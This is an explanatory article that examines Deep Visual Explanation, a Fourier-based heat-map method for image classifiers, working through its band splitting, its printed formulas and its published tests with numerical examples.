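# Splitting Feature Maps into Low and High Spatial Frequencies to Locate Evidence in Image Classifiers

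## What does it mean to split a feature map by spatial frequency?

An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a label, such as "zebra" or "traffic light". A convolutional neural network, the standard design for this task through most of the 2010s, computes a long series of intermediate grids of numbers, called feature maps, before it produces the label. To find out what in the photograph led to the label, researchers often turn these grids into a heat map that should be bright where the evidence lies. In *An Introduction to Deep Visual Explanation*, Babiker and Goebel (2017) proposed Deep Visual Explanation (DVE), a method that makes a heat map by filtering each feature map into a coarse part and a fine part and then combining the two. The filtering is an old signal-processing technique, simple enough to work through by hand on a row of seven numbers. It is harder to say what the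 two parts mean inside a classifier, which depends on what feature maps contain and how the network turns them into a label.

### From photograph to class score

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the input values by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a two-dimensional grid called a feature map, whose values are high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters and produces one feature map, or channel, for each. The next layer takes all of these maps as its input. After each convolution, most networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. Filters in the first layer often learn to detect edges and blobs whatever the task, as Birchfield notes in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Later layers respond to larger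 and more specific patterns.

Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so a window of 2 by 2 halves the height and the width. VGG-16, the network in Babiker and Goebel's experiments, has thirteen convolutional layers and five pooling steps, which reduce a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to maps of 7 by 7. There are 512 of these final maps, with 49 cells each, or 25,088 numbers in total. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last layer produces 1,000 class scores, one for each category in the ImageNet photo collection, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

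The residual network, or ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, also produces final maps of 7 by 7, with 512 maps in the 18- and 34-layer versions and 2,048 in the deeper ones. Global average pooling then replaces each map with its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every map, so the score can depend on where in the grid a response occurs. In a ResNet, averaging removes that information, except for whatever earlier layers have already encoded in the values.

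### CAM and Grad-CAM

An attribution map scores each image location by its contribution to the prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) defines it, for a given image, fixed classifier and target class, as a grid of importance scores with the same height and width as the image. When the scores come from 7 by 7 feature maps, they must be stretched to image size, so each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels.

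The ResNet kind of ending makes one attribution map almost free. Write $A_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that links the average of map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}A_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y).$$

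The second form only swaps the order of the sums. $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM) from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which pools with a sum where others use a mean. This changes only the scale. Each weight determines how much its feature map's average raises or lowers the score of this class. A feature map with a large positive weight brightens the CAM wherever the map is active, and one with a negative weight darkens it. The CAM averages to the class score, so it divides the score exactly among the cells, but not among the pixels, because each cell's value depends on a wide area of the photograph.

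VGG-16 has no such ending. Zhou and colleagues replaced its fully connected layers with average pooling and retrained the network, at a cost of about two percentage points in top-1 error. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the surgery by taking the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)},\qquad M_c^{\text{Grad}}(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A_k(x,y)\Big).$$

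The gradient at a cell measures how fast the class score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging over the cells gives one weight per map, and the ReLU keeps only the places where the weighted sum of the maps is positive. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every cell of a map, so the weights match those of CAM up to a constant factor. In VGG-16 the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging discards this variation. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) shows that Grad-CAM is therefore not guaranteed to mark the locations the network used, and that its maps are often bigger and rounder than they should be.

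There are many successors. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on methods of this type and found one common form, a weighted sum of feature maps passed through a final function. Most of the papers differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they take the maps from, and how they evaluate the result.

### What a bright region may mean

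People read a bright patch on an attribution map in at least three ways. They may take it to show where the network responds, where the object is, or which pixels decide the class. In a simple photograph of a zebra on grass, these may all be the same place, so the three readings are easy to confuse.

Response is the weakest of these claims. A feature map records responses by construction, without reference to any class. Adding up all 512 maps of VGG-16 with equal weights gives a picture of overall activity that is identical for "zebra" and "lawn mower". Weighting the maps by class helps, but the picture can still highlight regions that don't affect the decision. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, yet most CAM-type methods still gave that part positive scores. The formulas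 suggest that this happens because each map gets one weight for all its cells. A map whose upper half drives the score therefore also brightens the picture wherever its lower half is active.

The object's position is easy to check, since people can draw boxes or outlines and compare them with the map. This agreement, usually called localization, can be high for reasons unrelated to the network. In a test on 300 video clips, *READ* (2026) included a control map that always marks the centre of the frame, regardless of the input, the model or the target class. It still got substantial localization scores because annotated objects tend to be near the middle.

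A classifier may also rely on something other than the labeled object. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles and painted a white square of 5 by 5 pixels into the top-left corner of every automobile picture in the training set. The network reached 98.0% accuracy on test pictures with the marker and 63.0% without it. On marked pictures, the peak of the Grad-CAM map always fell inside the square, which is bad localization if the target is the car but correct if the target is whatever decides the label. Without the marker, the peak still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time. This is not necessarily an error, because a marker painted there would have changed the score.

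Discriminative pixels, in this sense, are pixels whose removal or change would alter the class's score. Faithfulness is how well an attribution map predicts that change. The common tests either delete pixels in the map's order of importance and record how quickly the class probability falls, or start from a blank or blurred image and restore pixels in that order. Selvaraju and colleagues instead covered one patch at a time in 2,510 images and compared the change in score with the brightness of the map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM scored higher than the other methods they compared, but its correlation was still weak.

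A faithful map need not outline the object. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* notes that a map marking only one small part can be faithful if that part is what distinguishes the class. Better localization also doesn't necessarily make a map more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort brain scans into three tumour types, with and without an added objective that keeps Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of scans, up from 27.24%. The insertion test improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion test worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The changes in the insertion and deletion tests are no larger than the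 spread between data splits, so the results are best read as a clear gain in localization with no clear change in faithfulness.

### The Fourier transform of a feature map

Spatial frequency is how many times a pattern repeats across a given distance. The distance can be the width of the photograph or the width of a feature map; in what follows it is the feature map. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites a map of $W$ by $H$ cells as a sum of waves:

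$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{W-1}\sum_{y=0}^{H-1}A(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{W}+\frac{vy}{H}\right)}.$$

Each coefficient $F(u,v)$ is a complex number that gives the strength and the alignment of a wave with $u$ repeats across the map and $v$ repeats down it. (Indices past the halfway point stand for negative frequencies, so on a map seven cells wide, $u=6$ means $-1$.) The inverse transform turns the coefficients back into the original map without loss.

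At $u=v=0$ the exponential equals one everywhere, so $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all the cells, or their average times the number of cells. This coefficient is called the zero-frequency component, and the output of global average pooling depends only on it.

To filter a map, multiply its coefficients by a grid of weights and transform back. The Gaussian low-pass filter has the weights

$$G(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

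with $u$ and $v$ counted from zero frequency in either direction. The weight is one at zero frequency and falls smoothly from there; $\sigma$, in repeats per map, sets how fast. The complement $1-G$ does the reverse. Filtering with $G$ gives the low band of the map, and filtering with $1-G$ gives the high band. Since $G(0,0)=1$, the low band keeps the whole average of the map and the high band has an average of exactly zero. Unless the map is completely flat, its high band must therefore contain negative numbers, even when a ReLU has made every cell of the original zero or more.

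When both filters use the same $\sigma$, their weights at each frequency add up to one. The transform is linear, so the two bands add up to the original map, cell by cell. *SPANet* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same property inside a classifier, dividing each feature map into a low band and the remainder, then mixing the two with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.5$, the result is the original map with every value halved.

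The two bands no longer add up to the original feature map when their Gaussians have different widths, as they do in DVE. If the low band uses a Gaussian $G_1$ and the high band uses $1-G_2$, the combined weight at each frequency is $1+G_1-G_2$. Part of the middle frequencies is left out of both bands if $G_1$ is narrower than $G_2$, and counted twice if it is wider. Only the zero-frequency component always has a weight of one.

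### Blurring and ringing

Multiplying the spectrum by a Gaussian blurs the feature map. By the convolution theorem, multiplying two spectra gives the same result as sliding one grid across the other and adding up the products, and the spatial counterpart of a Gaussian is very nearly a Gaussian. The low band is this blurred copy of the map, and the high band is the map minus the copy. On a map $N$ cells wide, a filter of width $\sigma$ blurs with a standard deviation of about $N/(2\pi\sigma)$ cells, so a narrower filter blurs more. Birchfield checked the equivalence on a random image of 64 by 64 pixels and found a largest difference of about $10^{-13}$, which is rounding error.

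An abrupt filter keeps every frequency up to some limit at full strength and deletes the rest. Its spatial counterpart is a peak with ripples on both sides, so filtering a map adds ripples around every sharp feature, an effect called ringing. Yun and colleagues use an abrupt filter, a mask of ones and zeros. They gave it a circular boundary because rectangular ones can cause artifacts, but a circular mask still cuts off abruptly and so still causes ringing. Babiker and Goebel chose Gaussians and argued that the gradual cut is essential for preserving the discriminative pixels. A smooth filter adds no ripples of its own, which is a good reason to prefer it, but this doesn't support their stronger claim, because the filter can't distinguish discriminative pixels from others.

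### A row of seven numbers

For example, one row of a 7 by 7 feature map might have a background of 1 and a single strong response of 8 in the middle. Its frequencies are 0, 1, 2 and 3 repeats per row, and a Gaussian filter with $\sigma=1$ gives them weights of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
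| Low band, Gaussian | 1.07 | 1.50 | 2.68 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| High band, Gaussian | −0.07 | −0.50 | −1.68 | 4.49 | −1.68 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Low band, abrupt cut after 2 repeats | 1.45 | −0.25 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 2.80 | −0.25 | 1.45 |

The original row and the low band both average 2. The high band averages 0 and no longer contains the constant background. The peak is split between the bands, with 3.51 in one and 4.49 in the other. Any isolated response contains both low and high frequencies, so splitting by frequency doesn't sort a network's responses into coarse and fine ones. The −1.68 on either side of the peak means only that those cells lie below their blurred surroundings, not that they are evidence against a class.

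The abrupt cut gives a sharper peak, but two cells drop to −0.25 and the values rise again to 1.45 at the ends of the row. Neither change corresponds to anything in the original.

Widening the Gaussian behind the high band to $\sigma=2$, with the low band unchanged, shrinks the high band's peak from 4.49 to 2.37. The bands then add up to 5.88 at the centre, where the original had 8. The average is still 2, so a check on averages alone would miss the loss.

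On small maps, the blur also wraps around from one end of the row to the other, because the discrete Fourier transform treats the row as if it repeated forever. If the 8 is moved to cell 1, the low band in cell 7, at the opposite edge of the photograph, rises to 2.68, the same value as in cell 2, the true neighbour. Padding the map with zeros before the transform and cropping it afterwards prevents this but mixes zeros into the blur at the borders.

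## How does Deep Visual Explanation combine the two bands?

At every cell of every feature map, DVE multiplies the low-band value by the high-band value, then adds up these products over all the maps. If DVE added the bands instead, using the same Gaussian for both, it would recover the original feature maps and simply sum them. So whatever DVE contributes comes from the multiplication. Babiker and Goebel don't derive this step from any account of how the network reaches its score. They call the framework preliminary and its ingredients heuristic, which seems fair.

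### From the pooling layer to the map

The procedure begins with an ordinary classification. The network processes the image, and DVE takes the feature maps $A_k$ from the last pooling layer, which in VGG-16 means 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Babiker and Goebel stop there because the fully connected layers that follow lose the spatial arrangement. For each map, DVE computes the Fourier transform $\mathcal F$ and multiplies the coefficients once by a Gaussian $G_1$ and once by $1-G_2$, where $G_2$ is a second Gaussian of a different width. It transforms both results back, multiplies them cell by cell and sums over the maps:

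$$L_k=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(A_k)\,G_1\big),\qquad H_k=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(A_k)\,(1-G_2)\big),\qquad S(x,y)=\sum_k L_k(x,y)\,H_k(x,y).$$

The next step corrects for "noisy activations", Babiker and Goebel's term for bright spots that don't help to explain the decision. An optional last step, targeted DVE, repeats the filtering and multiplication on $S$. The description leaves out the final enlargement to the size of the photograph.

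The whole method takes one forward pass. It needs no gradients and, unlike CAM, no change to VGG-16. The first line of the algorithm picks the class with the highest score, but no later line uses that class.

### Gaps in the printed formula

The formula above adds a closing bracket that is missing from the second factor in the original and could go in either of two places. Putting it after the feature map gives the high-pass filter shown here. If it went at the end of the expression instead, $1-G_2$ would be inside the Fourier transform, the transform and its inverse would cancel, and the result would be $A_k\,(1-G_2)$, the feature map multiplied by a spatial mask. With a Gaussian centred on the grid, that mask would delete the middle of the photograph.

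The same bracket is missing from the equation for targeted DVE and from the sentence that explains the formula, so Babiker and Goebel probably made the mistake once and copied it. A filter fits their text better than a mask, because they describe both factors as activations in Fourier space and praise the gradual cut of the frequency coefficients, which makes no sense for a mask. A less important ambiguity is the asterisk between the two factors, which could mean cell-by-cell multiplication, a convolution or a matrix product. Cell-by-cell multiplication is the natural reading, since Babiker and Goebel use a dot for the matrix product in their noise correction.

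A bigger problem is that Babiker and Goebel don't give the widths of the two Gaussians or their unit. They state only that the two $\sigma$ values differ, so anyone who wants to reproduce the published pictures has to guess them, and the guess affects the result. In the earlier row with a response of 8 on a background of 1, using $\sigma=1$ for both filters gives a product of 3.51 × 4.49 = 15.8 at the peak. Widening the second Gaussian to $\sigma=2$ cuts this to 3.51 × 2.37 = 8.3.

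They also leave out how negative products are handled. The high band must be negative somewhere, so some products are negative too, and a picture can't display negative brightness without some rule. One could set negative values to zero, take absolute values, or rescale the range from lowest to highest, and these choices give different pictures.

### A peak and a plateau

A simple blur can illustrate the effect of the multiplication. Each cell of the low band is half the original value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, on a row that wraps round at the ends. The high band is the original row minus the low band. The table applies this to two rows, one with a single strong response and one with a broad region of moderate response.

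| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low band | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High band | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | −4 | 16 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Plateau | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Low band | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| High band | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Product | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

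The peak survives and grows. The plateau keeps only its edges, because each interior cell equals its blurred surroundings, which makes its high band zero and therefore its product zero. The plateau's total response falls from 20 in the original rows to 4 in the products, while the peak's total stays at 8.

If a zebra's whole flank activates a feature map evenly, DVE will mark the flank's outline and leave its interior dark. That might be right for a classifier that relies on outlines, but it would be wrong for one that relies on the stripes across the whole flank, and the method can't distinguish the two cases.

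If both bands use the same blur, the product at a cell is $L(A-L)$. For a fixed response $A$, this is largest when $L=A/2$, where it equals $A^2/4$, and the peak in the table is at that maximum. After a ReLU, $A$ can't be negative, so a blur with positive weights can't be negative either. The product therefore has the same sign as the high band, and a negative product is no more evidence against a class than a negative high band is.

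Because of the squaring, doubling every value in a feature map doubles both bands and quadruples the map's contribution to $S$. A map with a peak of 8 therefore contributes four times as much as an otherwise identical map with a peak of 4. In CAM, it would contribute twice as much before class weights are applied. Some channels of a network produce larger values than others, and DVE amplifies that difference.

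The low band also scales the high band. Suppose we add 4 to every cell of the peak row, to get 4, 4, 4, 12, 4, 4, 4. The high band stays the same, but the low band rises by 4 everywhere, so the product becomes 0, 0, −12, 32, −12, 0, 0. The product at the peak doubles because the background is higher, even though the bump itself hasn't changed.

The total over the row is still 8, and this holds in general. By Parseval's theorem, which relates sums over cells to sums over frequencies, the products of one feature map with $Z$ cells add up to

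$$\sum_{x,y}L_k(x,y)\,H_k(x,y)=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}|F_k(u,v)|^2\,G_1(u,v)\,\big(1-G_2(u,v)\big).$$

The weight $G_1(1-G_2)$ is zero at zero frequency and small at frequencies well beyond the width of $G_1$. So although DVE starts from a low and a high band, each map's total contribution mostly measures the strength of its middle frequencies.

### Centre minus surround

Vision scientists had used the high-band half of this construction long before. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) modelled which parts of a scene attract a person's attention. They blurred and shrank the image in steps to get nine scales, then subtracted coarse versions from finer ones. This centre-surround difference mimics cells in the visual system that respond when a spot differs from its surroundings. They did this for intensity, colour and orientation,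 which gave 42 maps, and took absolute values so that a dark spot on a bright background counts as much as a bright spot on a dark one.

With the simple blur as the surround, the peak would give 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0 and the plateau would give 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The inside of the plateau disappears here too, but the response is proportional to the contrast, and raising the background doesn't change the response.

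Itti and colleagues also had to add up maps that aren't comparable, where clutter in some maps can hide an object that stands out in another. They first scaled every map to the same range, then multiplied each by $(M-\bar m)^2$, where $M$ is its highest peak and $\bar m$ the average of its other local peaks. This gives a large weight to a map with one outstanding peak and almost none to a map with many equal peaks. DVE doesn't scale the maps, so channels with large values dominate. It also doesn't reduce the weight of maps with many equal peaks, so three well-separated peaks of 8 in one map give three products of 16.

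In a second comparison, which bears more directly on the use of frequency, Itti and colleagues measured how many spatial frequencies were present in each small patch of 258 photographs. The first location their model selected had about 2.5 times the average frequency content, but rarely the highest in the picture. By the eighth location, the content had fallen to 0.55 of the maximum. Noisy areas contained many frequencies but had low salience because they were noisy all over. Itti and colleagues concluded that salience is more than local frequency content.

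Their model had no specific task or target, but it was good at finding traffic signs because they stand out. An attribution map is meant to show the evidence behind a classification, and a method that finds conspicuous responses in the feature maps can look right on many pictures without measuring that evidence. Babiker and Goebel apply the model's centre-surround operation to learned features rather than to colours and edges, which brings it closer to what the network uses, but it still measures what stands out.

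### The noise correction

Babiker and Goebel observed that $S$ contained activations that didn't help to explain the decision, and they applied this formula to remove them:

$$S\;\leftarrow\;S\Big/\left[\frac{1}{1+\big((-1\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}+V)^{\mathsf T}+V\big)}\right],\qquad V=(1,1,\dots,1)\,S^2 .$$

They don't explain where it comes from. It looks very much like a piece of t-SNE, the technique from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, which arranges complicated data points on a flat plot so that similar points lie close together. For two points $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the plot, t-SNE takes a similarity proportional to

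$$\frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2},\qquad \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2=\lVert y_i\rVert^2+\lVert y_j\rVert^2-2\,y_i\cdot y_j .$$

This is the Student-t kernel, which equals one for identical points and falls off slowly with distance. Van der Maaten's Python code, *tsne.py* (2008), computes all the distances at once. It multiplies the matrix of points by its own transpose and by −2, adds each row's sum of squares, transposes the result, and adds the sums again. *TSNE annotated*, a set of notes on the code, explains why these steps give the squared distances. The code then adds one and takes the reciprocal. The DVE formula nests the operations in the same way, including the transpose in the middle, and Babiker and Goebel use the kernel explicitly in a companion paper from the same year, so the formula probably comes from t-SNE.

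Deep Visual Explanation's formula differs from t-SNE's in three ways. It uses a factor of −1 instead of −2, so the expression is no longer a squared distance. It puts the row of ones to the left of $S^2$, which sums the columns instead of the rows. It also puts the kernel in the denominator, which multiplies each entry of $S$ by $1+(\dots)$ instead of dividing by it.

The rows of $S$ are strips of a photograph, not data points. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the formula compares strip $i$ with strip $j$, which has no particular connection to column $j$. The sizes match only if the map is square, as it is in VGG-16.

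For example, let $S$ be a 3 by 3 matrix with a strong response of 3 in the top right corner, weak responses of 1 in the top left and bottom left corners, and zeros elsewhere. If the correction removes noise, it should keep the strong response and shrink the two weak ones. The table follows the convention of array software such as NumPy, which adds the vector $V$ to every row of a matrix.

| Version of the correction | Top right (3) | Top left (1) | Bottom left (1) |
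|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, with $S^2$ as the squares of the entries | 33 | −5 | 11 |
| As printed, with $S^2$ as the matrix times itself | 33 | 1 | 11 |
| Row sums in place of column sums | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Row sums and −2, a true squared distance | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| Student-t kernel as a weight on each entry | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first version, the two weak responses start out equal, but one turns negative and the other grows elevenfold. The one in the bottom left corner grows because of its position. The bracket has the same value at row 1, column 3 as at row 3, column 1, so a strong response in one corner increases the result in the opposite corner, across the diagonal. Mirroring the grid from left to right should mirror the result, but the strong response comes out as 27 and the two weak ones as 11 and 4, with their order reversed.

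Using row sums would make the formula better behaved but useless as a filter. The bracket would become $1+\tfrac12\big(\lVert s_i\rVert^2+\lVert s_j\rVert^2+\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2\big)$, where $s_i$ is row $i$ of $S$. This is never less than one, so no entry can shrink. In the example, all three responses grow by the same factor, so a picture rescaled for display would look the same. The textbook kernel would be worse because it pushes the strong response below a weak one.

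The printed formula exaggerates differences in size. A response $s$ that stands alone in the grid becomes $s+s^3$, so small values hardly change while large ones become much larger. After rescaling, the weak parts of the picture look black. This could easily be mistaken for noise removal, and it would explain why Babiker and Goebel were happy with the result, although their software may not have matched the formula.

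The order of operations is also unclear. In the text, the correction comes after $S$ has been computed. In the algorithm, it sits inside the loop over feature maps, and each map's product is divided by a factor $K$ before being added to the total. The formula for $K$ contains $S$, which could mean the current map's product or the running total. Suppose two feature maps give products of 4 and 2 in the same cell and zero everywhere else. Correcting the final sum, as in the text, gives 222. If $S$ is the current map's product, the algorithm gives 68 + 10 = 78. If $S$ is the running total, the result depends on the order of the network's channels, which is arbitrary. It is 38 if the larger product comes first and 22 if it comes second.

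### Filtering the result again

Babiker and Goebel designed targeted DVE to produce a more precise patch for debugging. It splits $S$ into two bands with the same pair of Gaussians and multiplies the bands. They describe the method as removing pixels with less influence on the explanation, but it doesn't measure influence.

Applying the simple blur to the product of the peak row gives 0, −1, −12, 60, −12, −1, 0. Applying it to the product of the plateau row gives about 2.2 at each of the two edge cells. The ratio of peak to plateau therefore rises from 2:1 in the feature maps to about 5:1 after one multiplication and 27:1 after two. This arithmetic should produce a smaller bright patch whether or not the patch matters to the network.

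DVE is quadratic in the feature maps, the noise correction is roughly cubic in $S$ once the values are well above one, and the second pass squares the result. With all three steps, doubling a feature map can multiply its contribution by up to $2^{12}$, or 4,096, so a single large response may be the only one still visible.

Negative products can make targeted DVE highlight a cell where the feature map had no response. For a broad response with a gap in the middle, such as 4, 4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 4, the first multiplication gives 0, 0, 3, −4, 3, 0, 0. This is reasonable, as the gap is the lowest point. In the second pass, however, the gap has a low band of −0.5 and a high band of −3.5, whose product is +1.75. The cells on either side get only 1.25, so the gap becomes the brightest spot. Setting negative values to zero before the second pass would prevent this. Babiker and Goebel may well have done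 so, but they don't specify this in their description.

### The published tests

The evidence for DVE consists of example maps. Babiker and Goebel randomly selected images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 91 types of object, and ran them through a pre-trained VGG-16. They show maps for four correct predictions (zebra, elephant, street sign and traffic light) and four incorrect ones (traffic light, volleyball, warplane and letter opener), each with and without the targeted step. For four more predictions, including keyboard and unicycle, they compare DVE's maps with those from other methods and judge DVE's to be clearly interpretable.

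The paper has no scores for DVE. COCO includes outlines of zebras, elephants and traffic lights, so localization would have been easy to test for those categories. Testing faithfulness would have taken a little more work, since it requires covering the bright patch and classifying the image again. Babiker and Goebel claim that DVE finds a relatively minimal patch that affects the network's output. The pictures can support the word "minimal", but Babiker and Goebel didn't alter the patch to see whether the output changed. Many of the objects, such as traffic lights and street signs, are also conspicuous, so a salience map and an evidence map would probably highlight the same regions.

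Babiker and Goebel next blurred a photograph of a traffic light by different amounts. The network still recognized the light with mild blur but not with stronger blur, although the DVE map still marked the right region. They concluded that the network was focused on the right region but depended on exact pixel values there. This reasoning uses the map as evidence even though the map is what is being tested. If DVE marks the strongest responses in the last pooling layer, its map will stay on the traffic light as long as the light excites that layer more than the background does. The result is just as compatible with a map that tracks responses and has little to do with the decision.

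Babiker and Goebel also followed the maps through successive layers and saw irrelevant information drop out. Their last example uses an existing model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. They report that the map for a correct prediction falls on the most sensitive region. These photographs usually show one dark lesion near the middle of plain skin, which would stand out to any centre-surround filter, and even a map that always marks the centre would do well. A doctor can't tell from one such image whether the model is using the lesion's border, its colour or a ruler lying next to it.

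Deep Visual Explanation also presents speed as an advantage, reporting a running time of $64^{-4}$ seconds on a 3.6 GHz desktop processor. Taken literally, that is about 60 nanoseconds, or some 215 clock cycles, which isn't enough to read the 25,088 numbers in the feature maps one at a time, let alone transform them. The intended figure was most likely $64\times10^{-4}$ seconds, or 6.4 milliseconds, which is plausible for 512 small transforms.

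Babiker and Goebel contrast DVE with prediction difference analysis, which they consider too computationally demanding. That method removes patches of the image and measures how the prediction changes, according to *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019). DVE is fast because it omits this direct test of influence, which requires heavy computation.

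### The companion method

In the same year, Babiker and Goebel (2017), in *Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation*, proposed another way to make a heat map from feature maps. There is no frequency split in it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and t-SNE works by reducing it. In the companion method, the Student-t kernel turns the network's raw class scores into one set of pairwise similarities, and the correct label provides another. The gradient of the divergence between the two sets, rescaled to mean zero and variance one, gives a list of weights $\alpha_j$. The heat map is

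$$E=\sum_i\sum_j A_i\,|\alpha_j| .$$

On paper, this looks like a Grad-CAM with different weights. But $i$ runs over the feature maps and $j$ runs separately over all the weights, so every map gets multiplied by every weight. The double sum factors into

$$E=\Big(\sum_j|\alpha_j|\Big)\sum_i A_i .$$

The first factor is a single number, so it cancels when the method normalizes the heat map for display in its last step. This leaves the plain sum of the feature maps, which is the same for every class, so the KL divergence has no effect on the displayed heat map. The pseudocode contains the same double loop, so this isn't just a mistake in the formula.

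Babiker and Goebel show maps for six VGG-16 predictions, including a park bench, a cockatoo and a chihuahua, and compare maps for three more with those from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, another gradient method. They also compare VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The bright area is smaller for VGG-16, and they infer that a more accurate network gives a better visualization. Two networks are too few to establish that, and these two differ in many ways besides accuracy, including the layout of the layers that produce the maps.

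### What became of DVE

Hardly anyone seems to have taken up DVE. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no code, no replication and no application by another group. They found one later discussion, a survey by Buhrmester and colleagues, who include DVE in a table of about forty explanation methods. They describe it as working with the KL divergence and, in the next sentence, as using high and low spatial scales in Fourier space. The six example pictures have the same labels as those in the companion paper. The survey therefore merges the two methods, and it repeats the claim that DVE captures discriminative areas without testing it.

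Babiker and Goebel seem to have become less enthusiastic about heat maps since they presented DVE. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), with Goebel as corresponding author, call saliency maps superficial "hints" rather than actual explanations. They think such maps can help researchers find out why a model fails, if they have the background to read them, but are of little use to a layperson who wants to understand a mistake. This is less of a reversal than it may sound, because Babiker and Goebel had also presented DVE as a debugging aid, though the word "explanation" in its name implies more than that.

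Babiker's later doctoral thesis, *Deep Interpretable Modelling* (2023), is about language models built to be interpretable from the start. The news on Babiker's website, which runs to April 2026, covers work on language, reinforcement learning and models that combine text with images, but lists no successor to DVE.

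## How much image detail can the high band of a deep layer hold?

"High frequency" means something different in a feature map than in a photograph. In a photograph, it means detail a few pixels in size, such as a zebra's stripes, which might repeat forty times across the image. No pattern can repeat that often across a feature map seven cells wide. DVE filters the last feature maps of VGG-16, where high frequency means differences between regions of the photograph that are each about 32 pixels wide.

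The sampling theorem sets the limit. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) describes how regular samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, the Nyquist frequency, and how anything faster shows up as a slower wave. A photograph 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 repeats of one light and one dark pixel. The final map of VGG-16, the network from Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), is only seven cells wide. Half of seven is 3.5, and the discrete Fourier transform uses only whole repeats, so the fastest wave on the final map has three repeats, each spanning 224/3, or about 75, pixels of the photograph. Everything in DVE's high band therefore varies at rates in the lowest 3% of the photograph's range.

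### Fine stripes in a coarse map

Fine detail still affects these maps, but earlier layers change its frequency. For example, stripes whose brightness repeats the pattern 0, 1, 2, 1 have a period of four pixels, so they repeat 56 times across the photograph. A filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 responds to thin bright lines.

| Step | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Stripes | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 … |
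| Filter response | −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0 … |
| After ReLU | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 … |
| After one max pooling | 0, 2, 0, 2 … |
| After a second max pooling | 2, 2 … |

The final row is constant and stays the same if the stripes move by a pixel. The whole response is in the zero-frequency component, so the high band is exactly zero. DVE would multiply 2 by 0 and show nothing, even though this feature map detects stripes well.

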